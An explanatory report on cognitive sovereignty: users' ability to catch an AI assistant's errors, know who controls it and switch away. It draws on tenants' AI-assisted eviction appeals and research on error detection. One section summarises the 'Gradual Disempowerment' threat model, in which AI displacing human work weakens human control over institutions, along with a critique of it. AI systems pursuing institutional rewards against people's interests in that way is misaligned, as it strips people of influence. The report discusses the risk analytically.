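# Cognitive sovereignty as a design goal for AI: detecting errors, understanding control and being able to leave

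## What cognitive sovereignty means

Cognitive sovereignty is a recent term for the control that people keep over their own thinking while they rely on artificial intelligence. Writers use it in several senses, some about individual users, some about nations and one about the nervous system. This report uses a narrow working definition, in which a person who relies on an AI has cognitive sovereignty if they can still detect its errors, understand who controls it and leave it.

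Samuel Robinson, a tenant in Tennessee, appealed against his eviction without a lawyer, relying on precedents an AI had given him. The state's court of appeals found that his filing showed typical signs of AI use. According to InternetUA's *Чоловік використав ШІ для оскарження виселення, але той вигадав судові цитати* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a WKRN story, the cases he cited were real, but many of the citations had wrong dates, invented quotations or reference details that did not exist. He also misquoted the Tennessee law on a landlord's duty to maintain a home. Judge Andy Bennett said the quotation would have helped Robinson considerably if it had been accurate. The court upheld the eviction, and probably would have done so anyway, because Robinson was behind on his rent and had not filed a transcript or statement of the evidence from the lower court. Zachary Oswald of the Legal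 Aid Society of Middle Tennessee said that Robinson had no legal defence once he was in arrears. He saw the harm in false hope, since a tenant who trusts an AI's assurances may spend his last weeks expecting to stay instead of planning his move.

To detect the error before the court did, Robinson would have had to suspect the quotation, find the statute's official wording, which is public, and compare the two. To understand who controls the assistant, he would have had to know which company runs it, who else can shape its answers and whether any of them has an interest in the dispute. A chatbot on a property manager's website can look much like one from a legal charity. Leaving would have meant continuing the appeal through another assistant, a legal aid office or his own reading, without starting over or missing a deadline.

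Cognitive sovereignty is separate from whether the user wins. Lynn White, a tenant in California, was also behind on her rent and had already lost a jury trial when she turned to ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity instead of her local tenants' network. Tangermann's *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer*, citing NBC News, reports that she got the eviction notice overturned and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties. She said she could never have won without AI, which suggests that giving it up halfway would have lost her the appeal. She could have won with all of the abilities or none of them, because there are no errors to detect when an assistant happens to be right.

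People in this position are becoming more common in American courts. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a working paper by Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of USC, who examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. The share of cases in which someone went without a lawyer rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the researchers flagged more than 18% of those from 2026 as likely to contain AI-generated text. Flagging AI text is inexact, and the figures are only a rough guide to tenants because eviction cases mostly go through state courts.

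### Who and what stands behind an assistant

A tenant who types a question into an assistant is dealing with a model and at least one organisation. The model is a program whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

The *provider* is the company or body that runs a model and can change it or withdraw access to it. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. A *deployer* is a business or public body that builds a product on a provider's model and gives the model instructions that the user may not see. The Independent reports that the Alaska Court System is developing a chatbot to help people who represent themselves in probate cases, which settle the estates of people who have died. If the court system builds it on a company's model, the court system is the deployer and the company is the provider,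 so a relative who gets a strange answer has two organisations to ask about it.

A *hosted model* runs on someone else's servers, and the user reaches it over a network. The provider can change it between one question and the next. An *on-device model* runs on hardware in the user's possession, such as a laptop or phone. The user may not control the software, though, since the phone's maker may still be able to replace the model in an update. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The last two categories don't always overlap. A company can run an open-weight model on its servers, which makes it a hosted model for the company's users, and a phone can hold a closed model that its owner cannot copy or inspect.

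### The competing definitions

No one can clearly claim to have coined the term. Mario Brcic, a computer scientist in Zagreb, and the philosophical writer Amir Konigsberg each present cognitive sovereignty as a new concept. Konigsberg notes that Klein and Klein used the phrase in 2025 for the goal of keeping one's intellectual independence.

The widest definition comes from *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025), which describes cognitive sovereignty as the ability of individuals, groups and nations to "maintain autonomous thought and preserve identity" in a world of powerful AI systems, especially those that store deep personal memories of their users. The paper's introduction also gives a stricter version, in which people keep autonomy in their thinking and keep their identity "from being substantially shaped by external systems". This version does not mention memory, and read literally, it implies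 that a person could lose cognitive sovereignty to any system that had changed them deeply, even one they had chosen and were glad of. Memory still connects Brcic's individual, group and national levels, because people find it hard to give up an assistant that remembers a lot about them, and a company or foreign state that holds such memories for a whole population gains a means of influencing it.

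Robinson's problem fits Brcic's definition poorly. An assistant can misquote a statute to a tenant without remembering anything about him, and a false statement about a landlord's duties hardly threatens anyone's identity. Brcic's definition and the working definition overlap on the ability to leave, but detecting wrong answers plays little part in Brcic's account.

For Konigsberg, in *Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), the thing at stake is authorship. Cognitive sovereignty, on his definition, is the capacity to keep "genuine authorship over the process" that leads to one's beliefs, judgements and conclusions, and it has three parts:

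- *Displacement detection* is the ability to notice when a system is constructing one's reasoning or producing one's conclusions, as opposed to supplying information, prompts or alternatives that one then works through.
- *Process connection* is an active, first-person engagement with how one's judgements form, including the evidence, the uncertainty and the effort that went into them.
- *Authorship discrimination* is the ability to tell a conclusion that one reached by reasoning from one that one absorbed and endorsed afterwards, because it was coherent or agreed with what one already thought.

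Konigsberg's example of the last is similar to the tenant's case. Someone rereads a legal brief they produced with AI and cannot say which arguments they built and which they merely approved. A person can have one part and lack another. For example, they may notice that the AI is doing the work but have lost touch with what it is like to reason through the problem. Konigsberg presents the parts as conceptual distinctions and says no instrument yet exists to measure the capacity.

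Authorship and the three abilities do not always go together. A tenant who knows that the assistant wrote every line of his appeal has intact displacement detection and authorship discrimination, but he may still file an invented quotation, because knowing who wrote a sentence is different from knowing whether it is true. Another tenant may also let the assistant write everything, but compare each quotation with the official text, know which company runs the service and whose instructions shape it, and have a legal aid appointment in case it fails her. She has all three abilities, though she wrote almost nothing in the document. Konigsberg would still count her as having given something up, at least if she later became unable to build an argument herself. He comes closest to the working definition when he answers the objection that a tool can be part of a person's mind by asking whether the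 person could still think without it. But his concern is the skill that remains in the person's head, whereas leaving an assistant also involves files, contracts and having somewhere else to go.

The definition from security studies concerns brain-computer interfaces instead, which are devices that read signals from the nervous system or send signals into it. *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (Carter, 2026) defines cognitive sovereignty as the capacity of a state or an individual to "protect the integrity of neural processes against unauthorized external modulation". Carter divides it into legal control (ownership of neural data as a live product of thought, not only as a means of identification), technical integrity (assurance that nobody intercepts neural signals or injects noise into them) and political agency (decisions free of covert outside influence).

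She chose Singapore as her case because its regulators are unusually capable. By her analysis, the data protection law covers the information, the health authority covers the patient's physical safety, and the cybersecurity agency covers networks and industrial systems. A device could satisfy all of them while an attacker used it to make the wearer more or less willing to take risks. Her argument is about what the statutes and agency mandates would allow, not about recorded attacks. A tenant using a chatbot wears no such device, and he reads a misquoted statute as he reads any other text. Only the last of Carter's dimensions applies to chatbots, since a user who cannot tell who controls an assistant is poorly placed to notice covert influence.

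The goal of detecting errors, understanding control and being able to leave differs from all of these definitions and is more modest than Brcic's or Konigsberg's. It does not require users to author their own beliefs or keep their identity from changing, and someone who meets it in full may still think less for themselves than they used to. Its advantage is that each part describes something a user either can or cannot do with a particular product.

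### Cognitive liberty, intellectual autonomy and sovereign AI

Three older or better-established ideas sit close to this one, and people easily slide from one to another.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes *cognitive liberty* as a right to "mental self-determination", which includes control of one's own thought processes and freedom from interference with them. The paper traces this right through two decades of argument over drugs, neurotechnology and surveillance. It is a right against others, so a breach requires someone to interfere. Nobody tampered with Robinson's mind or stopped him from reading the statute, so his cognitive liberty was intact when he filed the false quotation.

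Cognitive sovereignty and cognitive liberty can even conflict. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* applies cognitive liberty to the companies that run assistants. It argues that a company owes people a justification and some process of consent or contestation when it restricts, on its own authority and at scale, an environment they have come to think with. On that reading, a provider that rebuilt its assistant to make people check more of its answers, for the sake of their cognitive sovereignty, might owe the same to users whose way of thinking it had disrupted.

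Konigsberg, summarising work in epistemology and education, describes *intellectual autonomy* as the disposition to think for oneself, resist pressure to conform and form beliefs on one's own assessment of the reasons. He argues that it usually faces visible pressures, such as peers, authority figures and propaganda, while an assistant's answer comes at the user's own request and in a voice like the user's own, so nothing seems to need resisting. That is a fair point about experience, though a person with a strong habit of asking for reasons would presumably ask an assistant for them too. The working definition of cognitive sovereignty differs because it concerns abilities rather than a disposition. A stubbornly independent tenant still lacks two of those abilities if they cannot get the official text of the law or find out who runs the chatbot. A more trusting tenant may have all the abilities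 and seldom use them.

Sovereign AI, or national AI sovereignty, concerns a state's control of its technology. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines it as the ability to govern strategically important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, while keeping enough operational autonomy over data, computing power, model adaptation and safety controls. It also distinguishes sovereign AI from data sovereignty (which country's law covers personal and government data), cloud sovereignty (where hosting takes place and who has access) and digital sovereignty (a country's broader control of its information systems). *Sovereign AI* (2025) sets out four pillars (data, compute, models and norms) and argues that a country's position on them is a matter of degree.

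A country could score highly on every pillar and leave its citizens no better able to detect a wrong answer or stop using the system. If the state runs the only assistant its courts accept, it is clear who controls the assistant, but leaving is harder. Brcic's definition tends to obscure this problem because it covers individuals and nations in the same sentence. He recommends that large powers keep citizens' AI memory on domestic infrastructure. That shifts control from a foreign company to someone within the country, which may benefit the nation, but users gain only if they can also inspect, delete or take with them what the system holds.

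### What changes when it is a design goal

If cognitive sovereignty is a quality of persons, the remedy is to prepare Robinson better. Business writing often takes this view. In *Cognitive Sovereignty*, the research and advisory firm Forrester bases the whole idea on data literacy. It says staff should ask what went into an answer before they trust it, test its logic with quick checks and know how to dispute the output. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't change the product. Kant, whom Konigsberg counts among the idea's ancestors, attributed people's failure to think for themselves to a lack of resolve, and a software company cannot give people resolve.

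As a design goal, cognitive sovereignty concerns what a product lets its users do. If an assistant helps a tenant with a legal case, the company can check whether it shows the official wording of a statute next to its own quotation, or at least warns the tenant when it has not compared the two. The company can also check whether the screen shows which company's model is answering and whether another business has given the model instructions. Finally, it can check whether the tenant can take his documents, and whatever the assistant has stored about his case, to a legal aid office in a form that someone there can read. None of these checks requires knowing how strong-minded a particular tenant is.

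Parts of this already exist in law or as proposals. *Reclaiming Cognitive Autonomy in the Age of AI*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites Article 14(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This requirement mainly concerns detecting errors, and CIGI concedes that some doubt the value of human oversight when the outputs are highly technical. Brcic's proposals concern control and leaving. He proposes that assistants collect memories only from users who opt in, and that those users be able to see what the system has stored and how anyone has edited it, change or delete it, and take it to another provider.

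*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a further test for handing work to an AI: whether users keep the capacity to deliberate and to evaluate the outcome, and still get chances to develop the relevant skills. A product might pass this test on the first day and fail it after a year of use. The review also notes that nobody has yet established whether making a system seem more human causes people to hand over more of their thinking in the long run, and it calls for controlled and longitudinal studies. For now, designers who want to preserve these abilities have to rely partly on guesswork.

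Even when cognitive sovereignty is treated as a goal for the product, whether an assistant "lets" its users detect errors depends on which users. A link to the statute is much more useful to a tenant who can read legal English and has an evening free than to one who has neither the skill nor the time. A provider could also meet the goal in name only, with an export button that produces a file no other service can open. Courts, meanwhile, still hold the person responsible. Thubron reports that in January the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit said that accuracy and honesty still matter, after a litigant without a lawyer filed false citations that appeared to be AI-generated. People in Robinson's position are responsible for every line they file, even if an AI wrote it, and the design goal is for the product to give them a realistic chance of meeting that responsibility.

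## Why keep independent judgement when the AI is usually right

When an assistant is usually right, most of the time spent checking its answers goes on ones that were correct. A tenant might spend an evening looking up twenty quotations and find only one that is wrong. Anyone who wants him to keep checking, or at least to stay able to, needs to give him a reason.

There are three main reasons to keep independent judgement even when the AI is usually right. First, systems fail, and someone has to notice. Second, people who depend on another party's discretion are in one sense unfree, even if that party is kind. Third, institutions treat people well partly because the institutions need them. These reasons support different parts of cognitive sovereignty, and none of them implies that people should think unaided about everything.

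### Someone has to notice the error

The fallibility argument goes like this:

1. An assistant sometimes gives wrong answers, and its provider can change it, so a good record does not guarantee the next answer.
2. Some of those errors do harm unless somebody notices them in time.
3. Noticing an error means comparing the answer with something that did not come from the same assistant, such as a document, another expert or one's own knowledge.
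4. People who rely on an assistant therefore need access to some judgement that the assistant did not supply.

To support the first two premises, Konigsberg cites a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks the model could handle, consultants who used it finished 25% faster and produced work of roughly 30% higher quality. On a task beyond the model, which required combining figures with interview evidence, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct conclusion than colleagues without it. This was ordinary consulting work, well within their expertise. Newer models might well get that case right, but the consultants' difficulty was that they couldn't tell which tasks the model was good at.

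The case for independent judgement is hardest to make when the assistant is well-meaning and more accurate than its user. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its legal quotations wrong, and a tenant reviews them all. There are 19 correct quotations for every wrong one, so his review reduces the total number of mistakes (wrong quotations accepted plus correct ones rejected) only if he is more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong quotation as a correct one. If the assistant improves and only 1% of its quotations are wrong, he must be more than 99 times as likely. A tenant who judges by whether a sentence sounds like a statute will fall far short of either ratio, and would make fewer mistakes by accepting every quotation.

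If filing a false quotation is ten times as bad for him as dropping a good one, the required ratio at 5% falls from 19 to 1.9. But how he checks matters more. Someone who compares each quotation with the official text will hardly ever reject a correct one, so *f* is close to zero and checking reduces errors however good the assistant is. He then only has to decide whether it is worth the time. So an accurate assistant gives people good reason to distrust their hunches, but little reason to give up the means of looking things up.

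The argument also shows only that *someone* must be able to notice an error. If an assistant tells thousands of tenants the same wrong thing about notice periods, one lawyer who spots the mistake can warn them all. But nobody else was going to read Samuel Robinson's filing, with its invented quotation, before the court did. Users most need a check of their own, or one they can easily get, when an error is particular to their case. A second AI system can provide that check if it does not share the first one's mistakes, though the user still has to decide which to believe when they disagree.

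### Depending on a provider's goodwill

A provider could run an assistant that never made a mistake and still have troubling power over its users. This concern comes from the domination argument, which is based on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of republican freedom, an idea he traces to the Roman republic. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* equates freedom with not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one of them at will. A doorkeeper who lets everybody through still has what Pettit calls standby control, since people get through only because he allows it. Prospect's *Just freedom* recounts Pettit's example from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald denies his wife Nora nothing but she is still subject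 to his will.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this idea to advertising and social media algorithms. He quotes three conditions from Pettit's *Freedom as Antipower* (1996): one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, can do so at will and with impunity, and can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make. For a tenant with a hosted assistant, the argument then has these premises:

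- The provider can interfere, because it can change the model or withdraw it. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as a hindrance, so interference could be as quiet as an assistant that stops mentioning a defence.
- The choice at stake, such as whether to appeal or settle, is the tenant's to make.
- The provider can do this at will and with impunity, at least where the tenant cannot notice, object effectively or go elsewhere.

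If all of these premises hold, the tenant is to that extent unfree, however well the provider behaves. The premise about impunity is the weakest, because providers answer to courts, regulators and customers who may leave. But these checks give little help to a tenant with an urgent deadline. OpenAI did not need its users' consent to retire its GPT-4o model in 2026, a decision that *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* estimates affected 800,000 of them. Many protested, and according to the paper, their complaints were then treated as evidence of unhealthy dependence.

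Greater accuracy does not answer the argument about domination. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on what it means for AI to assist someone, locates the wrong of domination less in who benefits than in whether the influence is legitimate. Accuracy still has some bearing on domination, however. Hamilton reports a counter-argument by Sparks and Jayaram, who think algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion and are free of biases due to mood, hunger or pride, provided that the people who run them are open to challenge. An assistant can also weaken one party's hold over a user while giving another party a hold of its own. Lynn White, for example, escaped her landlord's eviction notice by depending on two AI companies, and it would be odd to say she was freer before she did so.

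Some philosophers reject Pettit's account of why domination is bad. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Ian Carter (not the Carter who writes on brain-computer interfaces), who holds that dominated people are less free because they are in fact more likely to suffer constraints. On this view, a power that its holder will almost certainly never use barely reduces anyone's freedom. This is a serious objection to the case of the perfectly kind master. It matters less for commercial assistants, because providers routinely change and retire models, and users have reason to care about that on either account.

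The domination argument implies that a user should be able to find out who can alter the assistant, contest what they do and leave. If the tenant runs an open-weight model on his own laptop and nobody else can change it, nobody dominates him through it, although the model may still misquote a statute. Pettit's reasoning doesn't require the tenant to write his own appeal.

### Institutions that need people less

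The social argument is about what happens when nearly everyone delegates. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build it from six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
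3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. For example, a company can turn economic power into political influence.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, humans could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, which would be an existential catastrophe.

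Kulveit and colleagues qualify the first claim in a footnote, saying they do not hold that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to respond to their citizens. A state that relied on AI for most of its revenue and administration might be in a similar position.

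A more accurate assistant makes the loss of human influence worse, because it gives everyone a better reason to delegate. If AI wrote the landlords' claims, the tenants' replies and the clerks' summaries in a housing court, decisions could become faster and more consistent. But no clerk would be left to object to an unfair instruction, and few lawyers would know the procedure well enough to complain about it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people can lose influence while the services they receive work well, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

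The argument only partly supports cognitive sovereignty, though, because it concerns whether institutions need people, and a person can keep excellent judgement and still not be needed. A clerk who could do the job well without AI has no leverage once the court has stopped employing clerks. Keeping independent judgement mainly protects the influence people exert deliberately, since voters and customers who can't tell what a system is doing will struggle to correct it. The harm is also collective, and one tenant who insists on writing his own filings doesn't change the court, so the argument is better suited to public policy than to advising individuals how to use a chatbot.

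Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that disempowerment would proceed so smoothly. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that reinforces the trend, and leave out the conflict, mobilisation and resistance that have accompanied earlier technologies. People react to what they believe a technology is doing to them, sometimes before it has done it. This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default outcome, but it doesn't establish how strong the resistance would be, and Jedlička calls his historical comparisons mainly heuristic. The objection also assumes that people can see what is happening and organise without the help of the system they oppose, so if he is right about resistance, independent judgement is part of what makes it possible.

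### When the tool is part of the mind

All of this assumes that the person and the tool are separate. Clark and Chalmers (1998), as Konigsberg presents them, reject that separation in their extended mind thesis. Their parity principle holds that a process outside the head is cognitive if we would call it cognitive inside the head. A notebook can therefore be part of someone's memory, and an assistant that a person constantly thinks with could be part of their mind. Asking whether they can think "independently" of it would then be like asking whether they can think independently of their left hemisphere.

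The first of Konigsberg's three replies is that a notebook stores what a person already believes, whereas a language model produces arguments and conclusions the person may never have formed, so the two function differently. This is true of notebooks, but it doesn't defeat the principle, because brains also produce new arguments and we call that thinking. For the reply to work, Konigsberg would need to explain why generating ideas counts as cognition only inside the skull.

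His second reply uses Heersmink's framework, which treats a tool's integration as a matter of degree along several dimensions. AI does well on information flow, reliability and trust, but badly on procedural transparency, because users cannot see how it arrived at its output. This reply succeeds only in part. People have very little insight into how their own brains arrive at a judgement, so opacity alone cannot disqualify something from being part of a mind. Opacity is more worrying when another party can alter the process. A provider can update a tenant's AI assistant overnight, which nobody can do to his hippocampus.

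The third reply is that even if thinking with AI is extended cognition, it matters whether the person can still think without the extension. This is the strongest of the three replies because losing an assistant could leave someone unable to cope whether or not it was part of their mind. But being able to think without the assistant is too demanding a test of cognitive sovereignty. Many competent mathematicians could not do their work without writing, and nobody worries about their dependence on paper, because paper is cheap, comes from many suppliers and does not change its contents.

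The test is even harsher on disabled users. An autistic tenant, for example, may be unable to get through a phone call with the housing office but able to work out her position in long written exchanges with an assistant. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* collects research on users like her. The assistant doesn't penalise an unusual way of communicating or tire of a long exchange, and it spares her the work of reading faces and hiding her discomfort. For some of these users, the paper argues, the alternative to AI is silence. It would be wrong to tell this tenant that she lacks sovereignty because she couldn't do it alone, since the tool gives her a say. Her case even reverses the social argument, because a housing office that never heard from her now has to answer her letters.

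The other two arguments still apply to her. She can be misled by a false quotation as easily as anyone, so she needs a way of checking that suits her, perhaps a legal aid service that answers in writing. She is also more exposed to domination than most users, because she has fewer substitutes if the provider changes or withdraws the assistant. This exposure is worse if the extended mind thesis is right and the assistant is part of her mind, because the provider then has standby control over part of her mind. A better question than Konigsberg's is whether she could carry on, with her usual help, if this particular provider failed her.

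The extended mind thesis also supports the same paper's demand that companies justify restrictions on an assistant people think with, since these restrictions can interfere with users' cognition. The demand applies even if the assistant is only scaffolding for the mind and not part of it. The paper's examples of such restrictions include reminding users to take a break, ending or summarising long conversations, and sending messages on sensitive subjects to a different model.

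The demand seems right when a provider cuts off a long-running exchange, but much less convincing when it adds information. The paper distinguishes warning users about how a system behaves from trying to override how they understand their own experience. A link to the official statute does not change how the tenant works, but cutting off her conversations to make her more self-reliant would. The paper proposes a public register of changes to conversation conditions, settings that let users decide what persists between sessions, and a way to contest restrictions. It accepts safeguards against harms backed by clear evidence. Its argument is theoretical, and it does not establish how many users a given restriction would harm, which a provider would need to know before weighing that harm against the harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

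### Relying on someone who knows better

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) challenges the ideal of independent judgement by arguing that relying on experts can be more rational than judging alone. Laypeople who lack the training to weigh the evidence will often do worse by trying, so it is reasonable for those who know this to defer. On this view, people who insist on assessing everything themselves overestimate their competence.

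A patient, for example, can reasonably trust a good doctor without being able to assess the choice of drug, and she would be foolish to replace it with one she thought of herself. Konigsberg concedes that adopting AI reasoning can be entirely rational, but only when the person is competent to evaluate the output, understands the system's limits and adopts the result deliberately. In medicine, the first condition would rule out nearly every patient, because few can evaluate a diagnosis, so Hardwig's position is more convincing than Konigsberg's.

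A patient who defers to a doctor still has to judge whom to trust and for how long. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* summarises two philosophers' conditions for deference. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate only if deferring to it helps people act better on reasons they already have. Linda Zagzebski holds that deferring is rational only if the authority's judgement holds up when the person reflects on it. The patient can meet both conditions without knowing any pharmacology, because she knows that the doctor is licensed, that the treatment is supposed to relieve her pain, and whether it has.

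Medicine also meets many of the conditions set out in the three arguments. Other doctors can spot an error that the patient would miss. She can refuse treatment, get a second opinion or complain to a licensing board, which limits her doctor's discretion. She has also delegated to a person whom the hospital needs and who can object to its policies. Her trust would be much harder to defend without these safeguards, if her doctor were usually right but answered to nobody, kept no records that she could take elsewhere and might be replaced overnight by someone else with the same name.

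People rightly believe thermometers, which understand nothing, so Konigsberg goes too far in suggesting that an AI has no proper credentials as a source because it doesn't understand what it says. A track record can substitute for understanding if it covers the same version of the system and the same kind of question. Users therefore need to know when a model has changed, even if they never learn how it works.

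### Whether it is paternalism

Even if independent judgement is good for people, it does not follow that anyone should make them exercise it. A tenant facing eviction may have two jobs and a week to reply. If his assistant made him draft his own argument before it would help, it would use up some of that time to cultivate a virtue he never asked for. People with education, free evenings or a lawyer could cope with the delay most easily. Adults can already hire an accountant without having to show that they can do the arithmetic themselves. Konigsberg also acknowledges that his construct may reflect culturally specific assumptions about the value of thinking for oneself, and that traditions that value communal knowledge or deference may see it differently.

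In most cases this objection rules out forcing people to make an effort, but it doesn't rule out help they have chosen. Hamilton quotes Pettit's remark that an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. In Pettit's later chapter, a hindrance can reduce freedom even when the person welcomes it, but something subject to that person's own will does not count as a hindrance. So it matters whether the alcoholic asked for the lock and can have the key back. Likewise, a student who turns on a mode that withholds full answers, and can turn it off, is using the assistant to carry out her own plan. A provider that imposed the same mode on everyone would be acting as the doorkeeper, even if it was right about what was good for them.

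Rules that protect other people are a separate matter. Courts require litigants to verify their citations because false ones waste the judge's time and can harm the other side, not to develop the litigants' intellects. The social argument, that everyone is harmed if institutions stop responding to people, is a weaker justification for wider compulsion. It would force particular people to do unwanted work because of a forecast that Jedlička and others dispute, and it's doubtful that the work would even help, since people can keep their judgement and still not be needed.

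### Checking and changing course

These objections defeat the goal of thinking unaided about everything, but they are much weaker against the goal of keeping the ability to check and change course. The first goal leads to worse answers when the assistant knows more, and it would make reasonable trust in doctors wrong and the autistic tenant's independence a failure. The second requires that, when an answer matters, users can get it tested against something outside the assistant, find out who is able to alter the assistant, and move to another source of help without losing too much. They may do the checking themselves, ask a friend, a professional or another system to do it, or decide not to bother.

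This version still costs money, because somebody has to maintain the official texts, legal aid offices and competing services, even for users who never need them. The reason to fund them is that nobody can be sure how an assistant will change, and it is hard to build an alternative after it has. People also need at least enough skill to suspect that an answer needs checking and to understand the result of the check, and that skill may fade with disuse.

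How much independent judgement a person needs depends on what they are doing. Someone asking for a film recommendation can reasonably rely entirely on the assistant, because they will find out if the film is bad and will lose only an evening. A tenant about to file an appeal needs a way to check the assistant's quotation against the statute before the deadline, and another source of help if the assistant stops working that week.

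## How users catch a wrong answer, and why they miss it

To catch and correct a false quotation from a statute, a tenant has to suspect that it may be wrong, have something to compare it with, judge the comparison correctly and act on what he finds. Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. If, hypothetically, he has an 80% chance of completing each of the four steps once he reaches it, he identifies a false quotation 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and corrects it 41% of the time.

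Researchers tend to measure one or two of these steps at a time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies on AI errors and groups the studies by whether they focus on people's scepticism towards an answer, their efforts to verify it or their reliance on it. Someone can do well on one step and badly on another, so a figure for "detecting errors" means little unless the reader knows which step it covers.

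### Where each step fails

The survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found high awareness among both users and non-users that AI makes mistakes. But a tenant who knows this still doesn't know which of his twenty quotations to look up. Some respondents said they checked an answer when it looked suspicious, which fails if all of its errors are hard to spot. An invented quotation, for example, reads as smoothly as a real one. When people struggle to remember a rule, the difficulty is often a sign to them that they may have it wrong. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers weaken these signals, especially for novices.

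Once the tenant is suspicious, he can look up a statute's official wording for free. If he asked whether his landlord's settlement offer is fair, there may be no document to check the answer against, and a lawyer's opinion costs money. Even sources on the screen take time to read. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 licensed physicians answered questions with help from a model that cited passages from its sources. The researchers excluded questions with more than five cited passages because reading them all would have taken too much effort. They did not warn the physicians that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate with the model's help, but they also relied on it when they should not have.

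Even with both texts in front of him, the tenant may not notice that the assistant has left out the words "after written notice", or may not know that they matter. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) makes the general point that people need relevant knowledge to check an answer. The length of an answer also seems to affect how well people judge it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether a model's response was correct. Their estimated chance of recognising a wrong response was 54% when it was medium-length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. Short responses may give people too little to examine, and long ones may make the mistake harder to find. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the ranges for medium and long responses overlap.

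People may also notice an error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its ratings, and experts detected 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the system's. They revised 17% of them when the system was right and 21% when it was wrong. Experts who already agreed with a correct rating had nothing to change, and keeping one's own rating is sensible when the AI's is wrong. Even so, experts who were acting on the errors they noticed would probably have revised more often when the system was right.

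### How many errors slip through

Let *e* be the share of an assistant's answers that are wrong, and *d* the chance that the user flags a wrong one. The share of all answers that are wrong and that the user doesn't flag is then *e*(1 − *d*). The table uses invented numbers.

| | User flags 60% of wrong answers | User flags 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of answers are wrong | 4% slip through | 9% slip through |
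| 2% of answers are wrong | 0.8% slip through | 1.8% slip through |

Suppose a tenant has an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time and he catches 60% of its errors, so 4% of its answers mislead him. The assistant improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong. He relaxes and catches only 10% of the errors, but just 1.8% of the answers now mislead him, so he is better off than before and spends far less time checking. Then the provider changes the model, and the error rate returns to 10%. If he still catches only 10% of the errors, 9% of the answers mislead him, more than twice as many as at the start, when the assistant was equally accurate.

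Detection therefore matters partly because the system may change. Raising *d* from 10% to 60% lets the tenant catch one more error in every hundred answers while the assistant is good, and five more when it is bad. The improvement can look like wasted effort while the assistant is good, but it is hard to make after the model changes, because he may not know that it has changed.

The fall from 60% to 10% is invented, but evidence supports its direction. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on language models, draws on human factors research showing that people monitoring for rare signals miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the monitoring goes on longer. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* also warns that people's inclination to check may change as errors become fewer or more subtle.

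Besides missing wrong answers, a user can flag correct ones. Let *f* be the chance that he flags a given correct answer. A tenant who doubts everything flags every wrong answer, but he also rejects every correct one and might as well not use the assistant. Even a careful user raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a user flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones (these figures are also invented). He flags 12 wrong answers and 49 correct ones, so about four out of five alarms are false. If 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, more than half of his alarms would be real.

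Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in 1966, separates two things that affect these rates. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can tell wrong answers from right ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they need before they flag an answer as wrong. Telling a tenant to be more suspicious lowers his criterion, so he catches more errors but also rejects more good answers. Giving him the official text improves his sensitivity instead.

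### Experiments with rigged assistants

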